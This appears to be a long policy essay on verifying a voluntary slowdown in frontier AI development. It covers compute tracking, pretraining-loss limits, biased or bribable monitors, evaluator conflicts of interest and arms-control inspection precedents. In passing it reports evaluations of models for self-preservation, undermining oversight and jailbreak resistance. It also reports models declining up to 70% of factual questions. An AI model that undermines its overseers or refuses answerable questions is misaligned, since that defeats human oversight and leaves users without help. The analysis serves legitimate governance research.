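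A breach of limits on internal use leaves almost no evidence outside the company. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone at Anthropic records which jobs used a new model during the 14 days. Such records are feasible. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether OpenAI's models tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and the evidence will include monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Logs detailed enough for that assessment would probably also show when staff used each model.

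A log is useful only if it covers every copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights in a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. Even a complete log might not show whether a job fell under the 14-day bar's exemption for safety research, because a request to fix training code can leave the same entry whatever the code is for.

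Algorithmic research is the search for better ways to train models, and a breach may consist of little more than an idea and a few small tests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared six years of published training methods using runs of at most 10^19 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that speed, one chip could finish the largest of their runs in about seven hours, and no electricity supplier would notice. Companies eventually have to test promising ideas at a much larger scale, which is easier to detect, but a monitor would still have to work out what each experiment was for.

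IFP, a Washington think tank, runs into this difficulty with its version of pacing. It would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and, once they passed a threshold, encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety work or useful applications. Someone would have to sort research by its purpose, and companies would have a reason to label as much of it as they could "safety work". Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, agrees that limiting AI research is crucial but would prefer to cap computing power, which would at least mean counting chips, an easier task than judging ideas.

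### How much computing could a company hide?

Scher and Thiergart, like Shavit, would track chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could start immediately in known data centres, using security cameras to check that the chips they have counted stay there.

Chips could also help verify their own location by replying to messages from servers around the world, which would time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so this method needs better chip security than exists today.

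Even small gaps in the records would matter. If inspectors were tracking 4 million H100s and their records were 99% complete, 40,000 chips would be unrecorded. At the speed assumed above, those chips could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, in about 72 days. This assumes that one party has all the unrecorded chips and can connect, power and run them in secret, which would be extremely difficult for a company and somewhat less so for a state.

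A company would find it easier to hide forbidden work among permitted work in a known data centre. Within a 5% margin of error, B could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which over six weeks would come to about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the SB 53 threshold.

Even a small amount of computing can matter, because recent models need less than many people assume. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, and many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's latest disclosures. If that figure covers every stage of training, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss most of these models.

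Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given strong political will and access to data centres. But most of their methods need years of development, and they think it is difficult to tell from power use alone what chips are doing if a state is trying to hide it. They assume that governments are behind both the agreement and the cheating. A rival company would be an easier opponent than a state, but a developer has no right to inspect its rival's buildings or see Nvidia's sales records.

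The US government doesn't yet have all of these records either. IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, keep track of sales of US chips. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. These proposals are aimed largely at foreign developers, and any findings could reassure a company like A only if the government agreed to share them.

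### Why limits on computing wear out

A limit on computing power is a substitute for a limit on what models can do, and it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of the public data and published methods from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest scale, better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

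Together, these gains multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or nearly 1.9 a year. At that pace, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 53,000 next year. A limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 2.3 × 10^24 over six years to stay equally strict. Patel and Han worked at a tiny scale with public methods, and the gains inside leading companies may be quite different. But with any steady gain of this kind, regulators have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters.

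Distributed training also makes the clusters smaller. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, which is easiest when they are in the same building. Newer methods let separate sites do more work between exchanges, so several data centres can act as one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 5,000-chip sites that jointly carry out a large run. Companies would normally have little reason to train this way, since one big site is more convenient, but a ban on large runs would give a company that wanted to cheat a reason to split one up. Inspectors might therefore have to watch fairly small data centres as well.

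One remedy is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, whereas 100,000 tokens of text fit into less than a megabyte. The slow links could therefore carry responses to customers, but using them to train a large model across many groups would be very inefficient. Inspectors would need to enter the building to check the cables, but they wouldn't need to see the company's code. How long this would work depends on how far researchers can shrink the updates.

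### OpenAI's figures on its own progress

Unlike a limit on computing, a limit on capability would not have to be lowered every year. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports how well the company's models predict text and proposes using such measurements to set common limits for all developers. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

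The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is

L = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower loss is better. With four tokens and probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is about 0.80. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.2, so the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

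On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to see groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the 13 models in the data and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

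Figures like these could reveal a large change of pace, but not whether a company skipped a short delay it had promised. Even at the 2026 rate, six weeks of progress amounts to only about 0.018. OpenAI concedes that its test uses a small amount of text, and it publishes a figure only for each new model, so nobody could confidently detect a six-week head start from the curve.

The curve also shows how easily honest conduct could look like a breach. If companies had agreed to limit the use of AI in their own research, and one company's loss then started falling seven times as fast, its rivals would suspect a violation. But gw gives an ordinary explanation for OpenAI's jump: the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI likewise attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in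 research and computing, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this.

Comparing loss per token across companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. For example, company A's model might split a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, while company B's splits it into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. B's model looks much better per token, but its total loss on the passage is 227.5, very slightly worse than A's 225. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than they really are.

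Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes allows comparison between models that use different tokens. Companies would also need a common test. Microsoft has shown that this can work. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokens, so their figures are directly comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

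A more serious weakness is that loss measures only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and explained why he doesn't think loss is enough. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports that he compared several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

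| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models with other checks, including embedded auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

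Public scores on capability tests also leave out models that a company keeps to itself. Mowshowitz notes that the speed-up at Anthropic becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Based on public models alone, someone could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. IFP likewise reports that Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent acceleration as of August.

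Companies could also manipulate the loss figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen et al., 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but subtler cases could be ambiguous, since a company might change its training method for good reasons and make its loss look worse as a side effect. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

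Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, partly because companies could improve the standard over time. Their other main worry is that a limit on loss does not restrict algorithmic research. A company could save up discoveries while the limit held. If it then broke the limit, it might quickly return to near the earlier trend. Even if inspectors caught the forbidden training run in its first weeks, they might be too late to do much about the discoveries behind it, which the company would have made without breaking any rule.

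## Whether monitors with divided loyalties can be believed

A monitor who finds a breach in time still has to report it. Most of the evidence is in a company's job logs, code and conversations, and nearly everyone who can see it depends on that company. Evaluators need its permission, employees need their salaries and cloud providers need its business. A rival has the opposite bias, since it could gain from accusing an honest competitor. Economists and political scientists have studied both problems for decades, and some of their results suggest that a biased monitor can be useful if everyone knows which side the monitor favors.

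### What silence costs

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole analysed an organisation with an owner, a worker and a supervisor who reports on the worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide. She can't forge proof but she can suppress it, so the worker may offer her a share of what he gains from her silence.

Suppose company B promised to delay a training run by six weeks and started early, and an evaluator has found the job logs. Silence pays the evaluator if

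*b* > *r* + *qL*

Here *b* is the value of what B offers, *r* is what the evaluator would gain by reporting, *L* is what it would lose if its silence later came out, and *q* is the chance of that. If reporting would bring the evaluator $5 million in donations and new work, and keeping quiet carries a 20% chance of losing $50 million, B has to offer more than $15 million. If exposure would cost B $200 million, B can easily afford this, even if disguising the bribe as a consulting contract wastes half the money.

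Tirole's remedy has the owner outbid the worker by rewarding the supervisor for evidence. In this example, B could deliver up to $100 million to the evaluator, so somebody would have to raise the reward for reporting to at least $90 million. Rival AI companies have no common owner to pay it.

The bribe can be something other than money, such as early access to the next model, and an evaluator who wants it may soften a report without being asked. B could also pay the monitor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this arrangement to Tirole's model and finds that the owner can ignore the danger if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Evaluating an AI company isn't cheap and may turn up nothing. An evaluator who accepts a narrow assignment to stay on good terms with the company may also never come across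 a damaging finding that it would have to suppress.

Hiring a second monitor to watch the first may not help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of monitors who have no ethical motives and can each strike a corrupt deal with the next. In this model, monitoring fails unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Evaluators who chose to work on AI safety probably have some ethical motives, but the rewards they can expect are certainly limited.

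### When a partisan is believable

Sometimes the parties' own interests will bring out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who relies on people with a stake in the decision. In their model, these people can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose everyone knows that company B's logs would prove when it began training. If B started on time, it will show them. If B refuses, company A will suspect the worst, for example that B started six weeks early. A company that started only one day early would therefore rather show its logs. The same reasoning then applies to a company that started two days early, and so on, until only the worst offender has nothing to gain by disclosing its logs.

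This requires a decision-maker who knows what evidence B has and draws the right conclusion from B's silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision-maker is less informed, competition between interested parties isn't generally enough. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact will then help one of them, and that party will have a reason to reveal it.

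AI companies meet these conditions only in part. B can alter its logs unless it has published hashes of them, and it has an innocent reason to withhold them, because they may contain trade secrets. A wants to expose B but doesn't have the evidence. On some questions, the two companies also have the same interests. For example, if both are using AI to speed up their research more than the public realises, both may prefer to say little about it.

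Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole explain in *Advocates* (1999) why hiring two partisans can be better than hiring one impartial investigator. If a single investigator has to look for evidence both that B cheated and that it didn't, and her pay can depend only on the final decision, she has little reason to be thorough. Strong evidence on both sides cancels out, and nobody acts. The same thing happens if she doesn't look and finds nothing, so her employer can't reward thorough work without also rewarding idleness. Two investigators who are each paid to win one side both have a reason to look hard.

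The argument for advocates assumes that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works and that an impartial judge decides the case. A and B could hire advocates now, but they would still lack that judge. Using advocates would also break the condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that no payment should depend on what an evaluator finds. Advocates would therefore suit a hearing about a suspected breach better than routine monitoring.

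Andrew Kydd asked in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) when a state should believe a mediator who says that its opponent would rather fight than give way. A mediator who only wants peace would say this even if it were false, because it might persuade the state to concede. A mediator who favours the state would advise it to concede only if the danger were real, so is easier to believe.

Suppose company A thinks there is a 20% chance that company B has cheated. A monitor who wants to preserve the slowdown above all else might clear B 99% of the time if it is honest and 90% of the time if it is cheating. If this monitor clears B, A should still put the chance of cheating at about 19%. A suspicious monitor who favours A might clear an honest B only 70% of the time and a cheating B just 2% of the time. If this monitor clears B, the chance of cheating falls below 1%. If it accuses B, the chance rises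 only to 45%, because the monitor also accuses 30% of honest companies.

Kydd's argument works only if A knows that the monitor can see the truth and knows which side it is on. This gives evaluators a practical reason to disclose all their ties. It also creates a problem for B, because the monitor that most reassures A is the one B will least want to give access to its code.

Even a monitor nobody has bribed may not bother to check. If B almost always complies, an evaluator who writes "no breach" every week without looking will almost always be right. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes monitors answerable for monitoring. In practice, someone would occasionally stage a breach in secret to see whether the evaluator reports it. If a weekly check costs the evaluator $10,000 and 2% of weeks contain a staged breach, the reward for catching one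 has to exceed $500,000 to make checking worthwhile. The evaluator should also lose money for reporting a breach that was neither real nor staged, or it could report one every week.

Companies could fairly easily stage breaches to test an evaluator, for instance by adding a fake training job to the logs. Keeping this secret would be harder, and the test would fail if a friendly employee told the evaluator which jobs were fake.

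### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on monitors paid by the companies they check comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would cost at most plants, so many were probably not taking all the measurements.

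Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half of them under new rules:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
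- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a very low figure would have attracted more attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the plant hadn't chosen and paid them.

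The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The old system's safeguards had not kept auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them, even though auditors could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, needed recertification every two years and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

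### Running the scheme without a regulator

A public regulator backed the experiment, and if a plant submitted no audit, the regulator could close it and have its water and electricity cut off. AI companies have no comparable regulator over them, but much of the regulator's work was clerical, and rival companies could arrange that part themselves.

A and B could agree on a list of acceptable evaluators, with each company allowed to strike off a limited number of names. They could then draw one using a random number they generate together. The companies could put several years' fees in a bank fund in advance and instruct the bank to pay whichever evaluator is drawn. A separate draw could choose another evaluator to repeat part of the work.

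Evaluators would still worry about being struck off the next list, so the number of strikes has to be small. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Repeating 20% of the work would also achieve less than it did in Gujarat. If an auditor there files ten false readings, the engineers have an 89% chance of repeating at least one. The chance falls to 36% for an AI evaluator who writes only two reports a year, so the companies would have to pay for many more checks. Choosing evaluators by lottery also cannot make B give them access.

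### Evaluators and their ties

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, set up under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The joint group looks like the kind of outside business that the Forum's letter warns against. When NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address the possible conflict, and Anthropic didn't respond.

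The American Conservative puts Anthropic's payments to Accenture at $1 billion over five years, while Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over that period. In either case, Accenture has more to lose than its evaluation fee, because a harsh report could damage its sales of AI services. Its managers would know this without Anthropic telling them. After Enron's collapse, Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit for much the same reason.

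Credit ratings offer some evidence that such pressures matter. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

METR's ties are less commercial. The American Conservative claims that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. NPR reports that METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' models. That doesn't resolve the magazine's concern, which is about a donor's connections to Anthropic rather than payments from the company.

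METR has disclosed other ties. It has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its office is in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project it was describing had close personal relationships with them. It has recently adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they evaluate.

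METR publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. It is harder to know whether they affect which questions METR asks. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary first.

Companies can put pressure on an evaluator without paying it anything. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, though 20 or more are often necessary according to the AEF-1 evaluation standard. It got four days and cut back its tests, but refusing would have meant no test. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it.

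### Rivals as monitors

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results at the same time in August. To make the tests possible, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for signs that they would flatter users, help people cause harm, try to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as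 70% of the questions.

Both companies published unflattering findings about a competitor, and both admitted that the competitor did better in places. These admissions are encouraging, since a biased monitor has little reason to invent praise for a rival. But each company knew that the other was about to publish, so both had a reason to be polite.

The exercise covered only how finished models behave, so neither company could have used it to check whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down. The access was also fragile. *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, published by WIRED that August, reported that Anthropic had cut OpenAI off because OpenAI's staff had allegedly broken the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

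A rival's accusation can be valuable if it comes with evidence that others can check. If developer A accused developer B without such evidence, customers and regulators would reasonably suspect that A wanted to damage B or wanted an excuse to start its own training run.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees know the most and have perhaps the most complicated loyalties. Many own shares in their company, so they could lose a lot of money in a scandal. But *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Many of them might therefore want to report a broken promise to slow down.

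California's SB 53 gives some of these monitors legal protection. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting that they reasonably believe it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR or a rival. A voluntary six-week delay may also fall outside the law unless the company has written it into its safety framework.

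On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as METR's main technical contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had helped METR read the logs of the attack. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

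OpenAI says the three safety employees it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported a slightly different first account, in which the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator. OpenAI has denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, and said that using Signal was unapproved but wasn't the only reason for the firings. It hasn't published details of the alleged misconduct.

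The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss an AI monitoring proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

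In a separate case, OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and may have legal reasons not to explain itself. But whoever is right, if other employees can't tell what the three did wrong, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that OpenAI can't repair this with statements of support for openness, because it would make the same statements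 whether or not it meant them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a sensitive document, but he denies that it was sensitive.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with evaluators. Apollo's agreement provides some, but they limit this work to employees OpenAI has approved.

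An evaluator can protect its sources by not reacting to every tip. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that an investigation exposes the informant if it happens only when somebody has talked. Suppose that employees send a tip in 5% of weeks. If METR opened the job logs only after a tip, B would know from each check that someone had talked. If METR opened them in 80% of weeks with a tip and 30% of weeks without one, only about 12% of its checks would follow a tip. But METR would sometimes have to leave a real warning for later.

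### Combining biased monitors

A and B could each nominate an evaluator to examine B's records, much as each side in a commercial arbitration often chooses one arbitrator. The evaluators would see the same records and publish separate verdicts.

| | B's nominee finds no breach | B's nominee finds a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **A's nominee finds no breach** | Strong evidence that B complied | Probably a mistake, or a dispute about what the rule means |
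| **A's nominee finds a breach** | Unclear; somebody has to recheck the records | Strong evidence that B cheated |

To hide a breach, developer B would have to win over an evaluator who depends on its competitor, developer A. But A and B could quietly agree to be lenient with each other. A third evaluator, nominated by a smaller developer or an insurer, would make that agreement harder to keep secret.

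Rotation stops an evaluator from growing too close to one company, but Gujarat's experience suggests that it does little if the company picks the replacement. Rotation also loses knowledge, because each new team has to learn how the company works. Replacing only one of three evaluators each year would preserve some of that knowledge, and drawing the replacement at random would prevent the company from choosing it.

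Paying evaluators from a fund filled in advance would protect their income after a critical report. The agreement would also need to protect their access, perhaps by fixing a two-year term and treating early termination as a breach. Evaluators could still earn a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, if it depended on whether a second team reached the same result.

Staged breaches could then measure how good the evaluators are at catching breaches. A could write descriptions of 50 staged breaches, and a joint random draw could decide which ones a few B employees carry out and when. B would publish a hash of each description beforehand so that it could later prove the breach was staged. An evaluator who notices only half of all breaches would have about a 1% chance of catching at least nine out of ten.

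A perfect score would show that the evaluator was paying attention, but not that it would report a real breach after B asked it to keep quiet. A would therefore still want its own nominee present.

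## Whether rivals can be checked without losing their secrets

A company won't want a monitor chosen by its rival to see its training code. Arms negotiators have struggled with the same problem for a century. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

### Two limits on openness

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that many failures to limit weapons happen because inspection would reveal too much. The inspected side has to be open enough for the other side to notice a breach. But if the inspecting side learns too much, it may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. When the openness needed to notice a breach is enough to make exploitation worthwhile, no agreement will last, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

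The minimum depends on how tempting a breach is. In a slightly simplified version of their model, B keeps its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret breach succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A notices one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what B loses if the agreement ends, G is what a successful breach is worth to B, and *k* is what the attempt costs. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is its expected gain.

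Suppose A and B promise not to penalise their models during training for what they write in their chains of thought, because doing so could teach the models to hide their intentions. B thinks that breaking this promise would cost $1 billion and have a 25% chance of producing a better model this quarter, worth $20 billion. The agreement is worth $8 billion to B. B's expected gain from breaking the promise is $4 billion, and its expected loss is $2 billion + τ × $6 billion, where τ is the chance that A notices. A therefore needs at least a one-in-three chance of noticing to deter B.

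The best evidence is B's training code, which shows what B rewards and penalises, but it also shows much of what makes B's models good. This table uses invented figures to show how the two limits can conflict.

| What B shows A | A's chance of noticing a breach | Cost to B of the secrets A learns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished model | 5% | Nothing |
| Dates and computing used for each stage of training | 10% | $0.5 billion |
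| A written summary of what the training rewards | 25% | $3 billion |
| The training code and samples of the data | 80% | $12 billion |

Developer A needs to see developer B's code, because nothing else gives A a one-in-three chance of catching a violation. But B would lose more by showing the code than it would gain from the agreement, so they reach no agreement even though both want one.

Companies may not be able to reveal as much to their rivals as states can. Knowing where a rival's missiles are is mostly useful in a war or an arms race, but a developer that learned a rival's training method during a check could copy it without breaking any promise.

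Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however much B could gain by cheating. The main obstacle is that inspections could also expose other secrets kept in the same place as the evidence.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They never agreed to limit military aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have detected the switch. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI company might refuse inspections for a similar reason if its next model is worse than investors think.

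A refusal to be inspected can be mistaken for evidence of cheating, as happened with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites linked to the office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could presume that a company refusing an inspection has cheated, but that would be risky if the company has valuable secrets to protect.

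### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the early talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. It later realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.

The final treaty limited where inspectors could go and how often. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. By May 1991, inspectors had watched the elimination of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

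The hardest site to check was Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's 3.07, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

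Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant and checked every vehicle that came out, but they could not go inside. If a railcar was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could weigh it, measure it and X-ray it to measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its open canister. A difference of 20 centimetres was enough to identify a banned missile, and measuring it revealed very little about how the permitted missile worked.

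Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. They checked the large loads with a measuring tape and a rod.

The scanner at Votkinsk wasn't installed until January 1990, about 18 months after inspections began. Soviet officials then objected to its X-ray safety procedures and the way it stored data on tape, and three railcars carrying missiles left in March without being scanned. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. Settling the dispute took several weeks even though the two governments had a permanent commission for such problems. If rival AI companies had a similar dispute over a new sensor, a six-week delay in training could end before they agreed on how to use it.

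The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's page on the treaty. These complaints are weak evidence against the inspections, which had stopped more than a decade earlier.

### Counting covered warheads

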